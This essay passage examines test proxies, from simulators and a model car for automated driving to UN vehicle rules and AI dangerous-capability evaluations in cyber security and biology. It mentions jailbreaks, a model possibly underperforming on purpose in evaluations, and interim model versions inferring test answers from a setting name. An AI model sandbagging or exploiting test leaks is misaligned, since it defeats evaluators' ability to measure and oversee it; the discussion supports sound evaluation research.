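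If the delivery robot's maker tests all eight combinations of light, surface and obstacle, every gap is 0. But the combinations still don't include umbrellas, low sun or people carrying mattresses. Wiesbrock suggests refining the classes until the failure rate is probably the same for all cases within a class. The class "night, wet, moving" would fail this check if the robot coped with people without umbrellas but not with people carrying them. To notice that, someone has to think of umbrellas or see the robot fail at one, and Wiesbrock admits that testers can hardly refine the classes systematically with realistic resources.

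A random sample of real use doesn't have this weakness. If 4% of pedestrians carry umbrellas, then about 4% of a random sample will too, whether or not anyone has thought of them. This is the best argument for the kind of sampling that Nessler and colleagues recommend. A test proxy lacks this advantage because its designers decide what goes into it.

A small sample of real use can at least check the proxy. Suppose the yard tests put the failure rate at no more than 0.1%, and the maker then has the robot make 300 randomly chosen encounters on real pavements, with a person walking beside it who can stop it. If that limit also held on pavements, the chance of three or more failures would be at most about 0.4%. Three failures would therefore strongly suggest that the yard lacks something found on the pavement, and the maker could start looking for it in the recordings. Towns also change, with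 new scooters or new street lamps, so the maker has to repeat the check. Article 9 similarly requires providers to use data from after the sale to evaluate further risks.

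## Simulators and scale-model cars as substitutes for road tests

Researchers on automated driving have compared a proxy with physical driving on a small scale. They drove a model car round a track, drove a simulated copy of the car round a simulated copy of the track, and counted how often the two runs ended the same way. NIST's white paper includes no such comparison for its robot vacuum or its car.

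The *reality gap* is the usual name for the difference between a simulated result and its real counterpart. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that an experiment can be partly simulated. For example, a car's real control computer can process simulated camera images, and a real car can drive among simulated traffic. A tester therefore has to say which parts are real. A *digital twin* is a simulator that copies one particular machine, while general-purpose simulators model a generic car on a generic road.

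### A model car and its digital twin

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, used the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale electric model car. Their track was 11 metres long and 52 cm wide, with four bends and no traffic, and the car drove at up to 5 km/h. They built the simulated track from a photograph of the real one and matched the virtual camera and steering to the car's. The task was lane keeping, in which a neural network sets the steering angle from the camera image.

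The study tested three network designs, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, and trained each one twice, once on 30 hand-driven laps in the simulator and once on 30 real laps. It therefore compares two networks of each design, and some of the differences between them may come from their training data.

The researchers recorded the steering angle, the car's distance from the centre of the track, and the network's uncertainty. To measure uncertainty, they ran the network several times on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured how much its answers varied. The simulator gives the car's position directly. The real car has no instrument for measuring it, so they trained another network to estimate the position from camera images, with an average error of 2.3 cm.

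All six networks completed 50 undisturbed laps in their own setting. The steering angles on these laps were statistically indistinguishable between simulator and track, but the positions were not, so a developer who compared only steering angles would have concluded that the simulator was faithful. The real car took a less smooth path and corrected itself more often. Stocco and colleagues suspect that the causes are noisier images and the delay between the network's command and the wheels' response, which the simulator lacks. The same commands can produce a different path when they take effect late. At 1.4 metres per second, a car travels 14 cm in a tenth of a second, more than a quarter of the width of this track.

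### Which failures carried over

To make the networks fail, the researchers applied 19 kinds of disturbance, each at five strengths, to the camera images while the car was driving. This gave 285 pairs of one-lap runs. The table shows how many laps the car completed in total without leaving the track.

| Disturbance | Pairs of runs | Completed in the simulator | Completed on the real track |
|---|---|---|---|
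| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather (fog, frost, snow, rain) | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| All | 285 | 88 | 79 |

The totals are close partly because the differences cancel out. The real car did much worse than the simulated one when the brightness or colours changed, perhaps because the light in a real room already varies. It did slightly better with noise or a coarse image. Its failures were also more serious. In the simulator, the car ran wide and recovered in 45 runs and left the track for good in 152. On the real track, it recovered in only 15 and left for good in 191.

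The car passed 86 conditions in the simulator but failed 25 of them (29%) on the real track. It failed roughly 200 conditions in the simulator and about 180 of those (91%) on the track as well. (The published tables differ by a run or two.) The 91% is high partly because the real car failed 72% of all its runs. Still, both figures fit the rule for easy tests that a failure is informative but a pass doesn't show that a system is reliable.

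How well the simulator did also depends on what counts as agreement. Stocco and colleagues scored each run's severity by how badly and how early the car left the track. The scores matched in 58% of the pairs of runs. Counting only whether the car stayed on the track, the two settings agree in about 85%.

Attacks, by contrast, did more harm overall in the simulator than on the real track. In 36 pairs of runs, the researchers added a pattern to the camera images that was computed to push the steering to one side. The car completed 4 of these laps in the simulator and 14 on the real track. No attack did more harm in reality than in simulation, probably because noise in real images disrupts the pattern. The simulator was therefore mostly too easy a test of robustness to image disturbances and too hard a test of resistance to attacks.

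Stocco and colleagues conclude that developers can reliably test such attacks in simulation alone. This is reasonable when a network withstands the simulated attacks, because the simulator was the harder test. However, that happened in only four simulated runs, all with the same network design, Chauffeur. If a network fails in the simulator, the developer still doesn't know whether the attack would work on a real car, because Chauffeur failed 8 of 12 simulated attacks and none of the 12 real ones.

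### How a small car differs from a large one

The real track is itself a proxy for a road, and the model car's size limits what tests there can represent. At 5 km/h, the model covers as many of its own lengths per second as a full-size car at 80 km/h, but its braking distance is much shorter relative to its length. Braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is speed and a is deceleration, and with similar tyre grip a is about the same for both cars. At 7 metres per second squared, the model stops in 14 cm, which scales up to 2.2 metres, while a full-size car at 80 km/h needs about 35 metres.

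Braking distance grows in proportion to a car's length only if speed grows with the square root of the length. A full-size car 16 times as long as its model must therefore go four times as fast, so the model at 5 km/h brakes like the full-size car at 20 km/h. The same holds for cornering, where the sideways acceleration is v²/r in a bend of radius r. Delays are also four times as long at full size, so a tenth of a second on the model corresponds to 0.4 seconds on the full-size car. A maker could reproduce the full-size car's delay by shortening it on the model, but would still learn little about motorway speeds.

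*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) is more useful for choosing a proxy because it replaces the parts of a simulation with real ones step by step. It compares software alone, a real vehicle connected to a simulation, mixed reality (which combines real and virtual surroundings), and full real-world tests, and it divides the reality gap into actuation, perception and behaviour. The first two arrangements simplified important aspects of real dynamics and sensing. Mixed reality gave a more realistic view without making the test less safe or the car harder to control. The study also identifies which part of the gap was responsible when a failure did not carry over. A maker can use this to decide what has to be real in a test of a particular quality, which a single realism score wouldn't show.

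The main advantage of testing a robot arm in a digital twin is that testers can cause faults they would not want near people. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) used digital twins to delay an arm's commands, swap the roles of objects in its instructions, or make it let go of an object before the receiver was ready. In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task but broke a safety rule, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have recorded 82 successes. Testers can use these simulated runs to identify dangerous behaviour to look for on a real arm, but not to estimate how often it would occur there.

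### Two simulators in place of one

Many companies can't afford a digital twin, which may take up to five years to develop. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tried using two general-purpose simulators together as a cheaper substitute. They chose Udacity, which treats the car as a rigid body, and BeamNG, which models it as weights joined by springs.

A search program generated winding roads and looked for ones on which the networks drove badly. The researchers grouped the roads by the number and sharpness of their bends, ran every road in both simulators, and calculated a failure rate for each group. They then multiplied the two rates:

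combined failure rate = rate in BeamNG × rate in Udacity

For DAVE-2 trained on ordinary simulator images, failure rates in the Donkey Car's digital twin had a correlation of 0.65 with those in BeamNG, 0.58 with those in Udacity, and 0.71 with the two simulators' combined rates. Across the three network designs, each trained on two kinds of images, the combined rates correlated best in four of six cases. When the researchers translated the images to look like photographs, the correlations fell to between 0.34 and 0.52, whether they used one simulator or both. Those networks seldom failed, which may have left too few failures to predict.

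This study used the twin as its benchmark, so the correlations measure how well two simulators predict a third. Biagiola and colleagues argue that the twin is faithful because its steering angles match the real car's. But in the earlier study, steering angles were the only measure that carried over, while the car's position did not.

Multiplying the rates also makes the estimate optimistic. If a network fails half the time in each simulator, the combined rate is only 25%, and if it always fails in one and never in the other, the combined rate is zero. Multiplication suits a company that can run only a few track tests and wants to use them on likely failures. The higher of the two rates would be safer for supporting a claim of reliability, because a failure in only one simulator may still be real. Two simulators can also agree because both leave out the same thing, such as a slow steering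 motor.

### Lane keeping, rain and handover need different simulators

Suppose the maker of a Level 3 car, which drives itself but may ask its user to take over, wants to replace road tests with simulation. The table lists what the simulator needs to test three of the car's qualities.

| Quality | What the simulator must reproduce | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane on a dry road | Road shape and markings, camera view, light, steering delay, tyre grip | The user, and other traffic if the lane is empty |
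| Recognises lanes and people in rain | Drops on the lens, wipers, spray, reflections from wet asphalt, the effect of water on each sensor | Tyre grip, the user |
| Hands control to its user in time | The user's attention and previous activity, the alarm, the time available, surrounding traffic, any jolt that serves as a warning | Fine camera noise, if the request still comes at the right moment |

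The researchers deliberately removed traffic to isolate lane keeping, so the model car had almost everything in the first row. But it lacked the steering delay, which may have been enough to change its path.

With fog, frost, snow or rain added, the car failed 56 of 60 laps in the simulator and 53 of 60 on the track, but this similarity is no evidence that the simulator can reproduce a wet street. The researchers applied the same weather effects to both sets of images, and the real track stayed dry. On a real wet street, drops cling to the lens and bend light, and the road reflects street lamps and hides its markings.

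Testing handover requires the time a real person takes to respond (T_user), which no image can supply. A good simulation of the car may give an accurate T_available, the time for which the car can keep driving. But if the user is simulated too, a programmer has to choose T_user in advance. Suppose the programmer enters 3 seconds and the car allows 8. Every simulated handover succeeds, even in a million runs. If 2% of real users need more than 8 seconds, the car will fail a requirement of 99% successful handovers, and the simulation can't reveal it. An excellent record in lane keeping doesn't help, because lane keeping doesn't depend on T_user.

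The maker could instead put real people in a different kind of simulator, with a seat, a screen and perhaps a film for the user to watch. The simulated traffic must be believable, since the user has to predict what nearby cars will do. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that simulated drivers only partly reflect real ones, and that small differences in human driving and local traffic culture can change how vehicles interact. A user who takes over smoothly among polite simulated drivers may therefore do worse in real rush-hour traffic.

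### The UN rules on simulation, track and road tests

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. It voted twice because its members belong to two overlapping treaties, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. Under the 1958 agreement, a country accepts vehicles approved in another without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The 1958 agreement's version of the rules, UN Regulation No. 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

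Under new global rules, manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that their system is well designed and obeys traffic rules (WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026)). They also need an audited safety management system, a safety data recorder, and continuous monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use. The system must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and the second requirement is as hard to test as "detects targets as well as humans".

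A carmaker can simulate a child entering the road thousands of times. On a track, it can use real brakes and a dummy to check whether the car stops where the simulator predicted. Public roads expose the car to things nobody thought to include in the other tests, such as umbrellas and mattresses, but dangerous cases are too rare there to test one by one.

The rules also require test environments, including virtual tools, to meet strict credibility criteria. A late amendment, included in the text that went to the vote, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This is the most useful rule for choosing a proxy because it ties a simulator's credibility to a stated use. If a manufacturer has checked its simulator only for lane keeping on dry roads, results on handover fall outside the simulator's scope.

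The rules don't seem to be in force yet. François Guichard, secretary of the working party that prepared them, told AFP that he expected them to take effect in January 2027. WAM reported that this would happen "roughly one month" after the vote, but a named official is probably the better source. Countries in the 1998 agreement still have to bring the rules into national law, and a country that finds it can't do so tells the UN forum why (NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026)). China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4 (Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026)).

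The standard for sufficient evidence is less settled. A guidance document on how to interpret the rules was still in draft this spring, with further work due by September (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)). A separate workshop in May on extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules listed uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points that still needed agreement (GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*). These points determine whether a narrow pass in simulation should count as a pass.

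### Can a few real runs anchor many simulated ones?

To show that a simulator is credible, a maker has to compare its results with real runs. For the most dangerous cases, this requires the data that the simulator was supposed to replace. The usual reply is that a few well-chosen real runs can validate many simulated ones. Whether this works depends on what the maker wants to claim.

Suppose the claim is a limit on the failure rate. A car can fail on the road either in a case that it also fails in the simulator or in one that it passes there. So

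failure rate on the road ≤ failure rate in the simulator + rate of missed failures

where a missed failure is a case that the car passes in the simulator but fails on the road. Simulated runs can pin down the first term as precisely as the maker likes. Only real runs can limit the second. By the 3/n bound, a claim of 0.1% still takes at least 3,000 randomly chosen real runs without a missed failure, as many as without a simulator. Unless the maker knows something more about how the car fails, a few real runs can't anchor a claim this strong.

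Simulation helps more when the maker only wants to estimate a failure rate. The maker can correct the average from the real runs by how typical those cases were in the simulator. With a suitable correction and plenty of simulated runs, n real runs are worth about

n ÷ (1 − ρ²)

real runs without a simulator, where ρ is the correlation between passing in the simulator and passing in reality. The model car's results give a ρ of about 0.63, so 100 real runs would be worth about 170. For 100 runs to be worth 1,000, ρ would have to be about 0.95. The model car failed most of its runs, and the correlation could be quite different for a car that hardly ever fails.

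Real tests can best support simulated ones where physics limits what can happen between the tested cases. *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that physical behaviour is usually continuous and often monotonic, meaning it changes in one direction. If a car stops in time at 60 km/h, it will also stop in time at 50 km/h under the same conditions. A few braking tests near the critical speed can therefore support many simulated ones. Decision software lacks this regularity, so real runs with a pedestrian at 20 and 30 metres don't support the simulated result at 25 metres.

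Choosing real runs by the network's uncertainty also helps find failures. After the car had passed 86 conditions in the simulator, Stocco and colleagues checked what they would have found by repeating only those in which each network was more uncertain than its median. Those 42 real runs would have found 21 of the 25 failures, compared with about 12 for a random 42. They reported the misses as 5%, which is 4 failures out of 86 runs, but those 4 were 16% of all the failures, and in each the car left the track for good. A maker who needs a failure rate as well as a list of faults should add some random runs from the conditions that looked safe.

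A maker can't test a simulator's accuracy on the same real runs used to adjust it, because the maker has already made the simulator fit those runs. A maker with 40 real runs might use 20 to set the tyre grip and steering delay and keep the other 20 to check the result. Even if the simulator matches all 20 of those, it could still fail to match as many as 14% of real runs.

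## Substitute tasks for dangerous capabilities in cyber security and biology

A car maker can check a simulator against at least a few real runs. A developer testing whether an AI model could help someone attack a power grid or make a dangerous virus cannot do this, because nobody is allowed to run the real task even once. The developer also often wants to show that the model cannot do something, while the car maker wants to show that the car can.

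### A 2024 argument that a model cannot help attackers

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) drafted one for the risk of AI-enabled cyber attacks. They use an *inability argument*, in which the risk is acceptable because the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards.

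The argument starts with a *risk model*, which specifies an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. Developers begin with the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern in harder ones.

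The developers then choose *proxy tasks*, which are feasible to test and should correlate with the dangerous ability. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. A program can score these by checking whether the player found the string. For comparison, people at each skill level attempt the same exercises with only internet search to help them. If a non-expert using the model matches the apprentices' score, the inability claim fails.

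For the tasks to be adequate, the template also requires that failure on them imply that the risk model is of no concern. This is a much stronger requirement than correlation. Models that solve more exercises may well be better attackers, but a model that solves none could still be dangerous if it is good at something the exercises leave out.

A test used to show that a system cannot do something must be no harder than the real task, so these exercises must be no harder than a real attack. They are clearly easier in some respects, because they are small and self-contained, the player knows there is a flaw to find, and nobody is defending the system. A model that fails under these conditions would probably fail against a real network too.

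Other differences make the exercises harder. An evaluator may give the model worse prompts, weaker tools or less computing time than a determined attacker would. Goemans and colleagues call this *underelicitation*. They want evaluators to keep improving the prompts and tools, and to train the model further on similar tasks, until further effort brings little gain. Even then, a state might train the model on a collection of software flaws that the evaluators don't have, so they suggest setting the pass mark low enough to leave a margin. They also consider the possibility that a model underperforms on purpose, which they thought very unlikely with the models of 2024.

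Testing too few attempts can also hide a dangerous capability. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on one in ten on average has a 35% chance of failing ten in a row, so ten failures are weak evidence that it can't do the task. An attacker who can run the same model 30 times has a 96% chance of at least one success. A claim that a model can't do a task therefore has to state how many attempts the attacker gets, and evaluators need to run many more than ten.

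Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators using their template to pick tasks on which the model does badly, and that skills that look harmless individually may be dangerous together. They present the template as a proof of concept that makes existing reasoning explicit. It did this well, but its examples have not kept up with changes in the models.

### A simulated company network that models can now finish

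The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a harder proxy, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model attempts a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Unlike capture-the-flag exercises, which test skills one at a time, the attack requires the model to chain skills together across many machines. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps form nine milestones, so evaluators can also score partial progress.

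In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

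With ten attempts each, the two Mythos checkpoints have success rates with 95% confidence intervals of about 7% to 65% and about 26% to 88%. The intervals overlap so much that these runs alone don't show that the newer checkpoint is better at this cyber range. The overlap hardly matters for a claim that a model cannot do the task, because a single success disproves that claim.

The scores for partial progress gave some warning. Suppose a model has one try at each of the 32 steps and the same probability of completing each one. At 90% per step it finishes the whole attack about 3% of the time, and at 96% about 27%. Real models can retry a step, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a model that has never finished may be one modest improvement away from finishing regularly. A developer who recorded only "0 of 10" would miss that the model usually got halfway, which is a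 reason to worry.

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the section with ordinary IT systems. The failure was therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May the newer checkpoint completed this range too, in 3 of 10 attempts, so anyone who had claimed inability based on the April result would have had to withdraw the claim.

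### What the range leaves out

AISI's networks have no active defenders and lack defensive tools that real networks often have. The model starts with access to the network and faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. These networks are therefore easier to attack than those of a well-defended company. AISI still listed the missing defences in a later comparison of open-weight models.

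These omissions made failures more convincing, but they limit what a success can show. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone gives it access, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI also expects ranges without defences to stop distinguishing the best models from each other, because those models will all complete them.

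The same thing has already happened to AISI's set of narrower tasks. AISI uses them to estimate the task length, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth when AISI removed the limit.

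The token limit keeps results comparable over time, which is AISI's aim for this set. But attackers can use more tokens, and AISI says that results under the limit understate what models can do, so a failure under it would be poor evidence of inability. On the ranges, where AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, performance was still rising when models reached that limit.

An inability claim also goes out of date as models improve. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even that trend. If a developer sets the pass mark so that the dangerous tasks are four times as long as the ones the model can do, that margin covers two doublings, which would take 16 months at the first rate but only about nine at the second. Newer versions may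 close that gap sooner.

### How OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability, with safeguards for each. A model reaches the Critical level for cyber security if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity and turn them into working attacks on many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

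OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) states that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI had assessed earlier models at High, one level below. The phrase "cannot rule out" fits a situation in which an inability argument no longer holds. The argument is that a model is not dangerous if it fails the test tasks, which implies nothing about a model that passes them. A developer whose model passes has lost this evidence of safety but does not yet have evidence of danger.

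OpenAI needed harder tests to show that Astra had the ability, and it described them on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Experts tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

The benchmarks were less useful for this purpose. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in one browser component, but it may have seen some of these flaws in training, which makes its successes less convincing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a run in which the model failed with the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and succeeded with that one. OpenAI built a replacement from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra far outperformed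 its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this set too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The security company Irregular also tested the model on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
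| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and the older model did worse on Easy challenges than on any others except Elite. This is a problem for the 2024 template, which assumes that a model that fails the easiest scenarios is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. Evaluators who tested GPT-5.6 Sol on only a few Easy challenges could have seen it fail them all and missed what it could do on Hard ones.

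Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, but the two tested different things. In Irregular's example of a browser attack, the testers had switched off one of the browser's main protections, while OpenAI reports an attack that bypassed it. OpenAI's definition also requires success against "many" hardened systems, and its public evidence describes only two, which is weak support for "many". The designation still makes sense as a precaution, because a mistaken designation causes some delay and inconvenience, while a missed one could leave a dangerous model without adequate protection.

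### Testing the safeguards instead

Once a model can cause the harm, its developer can no longer base a safety argument on the model's inability to do so. Goemans and colleagues mention two alternatives. The developer can argue that safeguards prevent the harm (*control*) or that the model could cause it but reliably won't (*trustworthiness*). In tests of either claim, the simulated attackers must be at least as skilled and persistent as real ones.

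OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker with ten of them would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. But real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, such as programs that monitor for misuse and staff who investigate new jailbreaks. The refusal rate for single requests therefore doesn't show how often a persistent attacker would succeed. A suitable proxy would be a test in which skilled people attack the complete system for as long as a real attacker might, with a count of how often they get usable help.

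AISI is making a corresponding change to the defence by building ranges with active monitoring and a simulated response to intruders. Success in these ranges could finally support a claim about defended networks. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the simulated defence might be better than a small hospital's.

### Written tests of biological knowledge

In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles for novices is laboratory skill, especially *tacit knowledge*, which people pick up by practice and rarely write down. Its main proxies are four written tests about laboratory problems, such as what went wrong in an experiment. The system card compares Astra's scores with thresholds based on experts.

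| Test | Questions | Expert threshold | Astra | Astra if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some questions with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, errors in well-known published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

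The last column counts refusals as correct because Astra refuses many questions for safety reasons. This gives the highest score the model could have reached, which is the right figure for a test of inability. On the tacit-knowledge test, it moves Astra from below the threshold to above it. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves out refused questions, which would make the tacit-knowledge score about 86%. Readers who compare biology scores from two sources should first check how each one treats refusals.

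Astra passed three of the four tests, counting refusals as correct, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. OpenAI may retire two of the tests because models are reaching the limit of what those tests can measure. It also writes that laboratory studies could still change its conclusion. This caution is sensible because the High level concerns what a novice can do with the model, while all four tests measure whether the model knows what an expert knows. The tests include no novices and no practical tasks.

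For the higher, Critical level, OpenAI uses proxies that are less like the real task, and it is fairly open about the gap. In one, the model predicts how small changes affect a well-studied human protein. OpenAI considers this easier than designing something new, so low scores may indicate limited ability. The threshold is an R² of 0.60, meaning that the predictions account for 60% of the variation in the laboratory measurements. Astra reached 0.40. OpenAI chose the threshold with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts, but there is no evidence yet that a model becomes dangerous at 0.60 on this protein.

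OpenAI is retiring another of these tests, partly because of a leak. The model had to find the one protein in each group of five that binds to a target, without being told that only one does. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from the name of a setting in the test environment.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025.

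Participants worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a common laboratory virus that isn't known to cause disease. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked but could not ask another person for help. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

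The trial shared several properties with real use that written tests lack.

| Property | Written test | Laboratory trial | Real misuse by a novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who words the question | An expert | The novice | The novice |
| Who has to notice a wrong answer | The examiner, afterwards | The novice, during the work | The novice, during the work |
| Manual work | None | Weeks of it | Necessary |
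| Laboratory and supplies | Not needed | Provided | The person must obtain them |
| Steps joined into one project | No | No, separate tasks | Yes |

The second row may explain much of the result. An expert can spot a poor suggestion and ask a better question, while a novice may follow the suggestion for days. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, possibly because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it.

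Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly all sessions. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

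The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the data also fit slight harm or a success rate more than twice as high. This analysis deserves less weight than the preregistered comparison because the researchers chose it after the results were in.

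### Why the trial doesn't settle the matter

The main comparison depends on the nine participants who finished. If three more participants with AI had finished, the AI group's success rate would have been about 1.4 times the other group's instead of 0.8 times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and practised forecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a finding of no significant difference is very weak evidence that there was none.

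The rule about easier and harder tests is also inconclusive here. The trial was easier than real misuse in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and simplified some tasks, but harder in others, because participants could not study outside the sessions, get help from anyone or continue after eight weeks. The trial also measures a ratio between two groups, which can rise or fall when difficulty changes. On the cell-growing task, 55.3% succeeded without AI, so even a perfect assistant could have raised success by a factor of only 1.8. On a task so hard that nearly everyone fails, the ratio depends on a few people's results. A good proxy for measuring how much AI helps therefore needs a task that some unaided novices can complete but most cannot.

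The models are also old by now. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Newer systems may have removed some causes of failure, above all the wrong DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology systems that make far fewer such errors, and they advise against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Better information from a model is less likely, by itself, to improve poor manual technique.

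The participants may not have got the most out of the models, either. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. But people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The trial is good evidence that expert-level answers didn't turn these novices into competent laboratory workers in the summer of 2025. Someone would have to repeat it to find out whether the same is true of a model released in 2026.

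### A score for how similar two tasks are

Trials like this are slow and expensive, so it would help to know in advance which cheaper tasks predict the dangerous one. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to find out. They measure *uplift*, defined as

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

Their table of earlier studies includes a test by Anthropic in which people who wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons scored 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it. In the laboratory trial, where participants could use the same model among others, the estimated ratio was 1.4. This is only a hint that written plans overstate practical help, because the participants, tasks and scoring all differed.

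Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing each task by 18 numbers that cover the thinking it requires, the fields of knowledge involved, the resources it needs and the risk it carries. A formula turns two such descriptions into a similarity score. Researchers then measure uplift on pairs of harmless tasks and check how well uplift on one task predicts uplift on the other at each degree of similarity. They may extend a proxy's results to the dangerous task only if the proxy predicts uplift on similar tasks with an *out-of-sample* R² above 0.25, measured on cases not used to fit the prediction.

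This improves on the NIST taxonomy because it checks similarity against data. The worked example is less convincing. The proxy task is to design a procedure for making a harmless protein, and the target is to write a plan for acquiring biological materials. Both are writing tasks, and none of the 18 numbers measures manual skill, which the laboratory trial suggests may be what novices lack. Four of the numbers describe risk, so a safe proxy is rated less similar to its target because it is safe, as it would be in NIST's comparison of the car and the vacuum.

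The example gives a similarity of 0.78 and an 88% chance that the proxy is valid, but Vaccaro and colleagues assumed the values behind the 88% for illustration. With the same values, a proxy with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid. The similarity formula is also flawed because doubling all the weights halves the score, even though the relative importance of the features stays the same. Vaccaro and colleagues say the details still need testing, and these numbers aren't ready to use.

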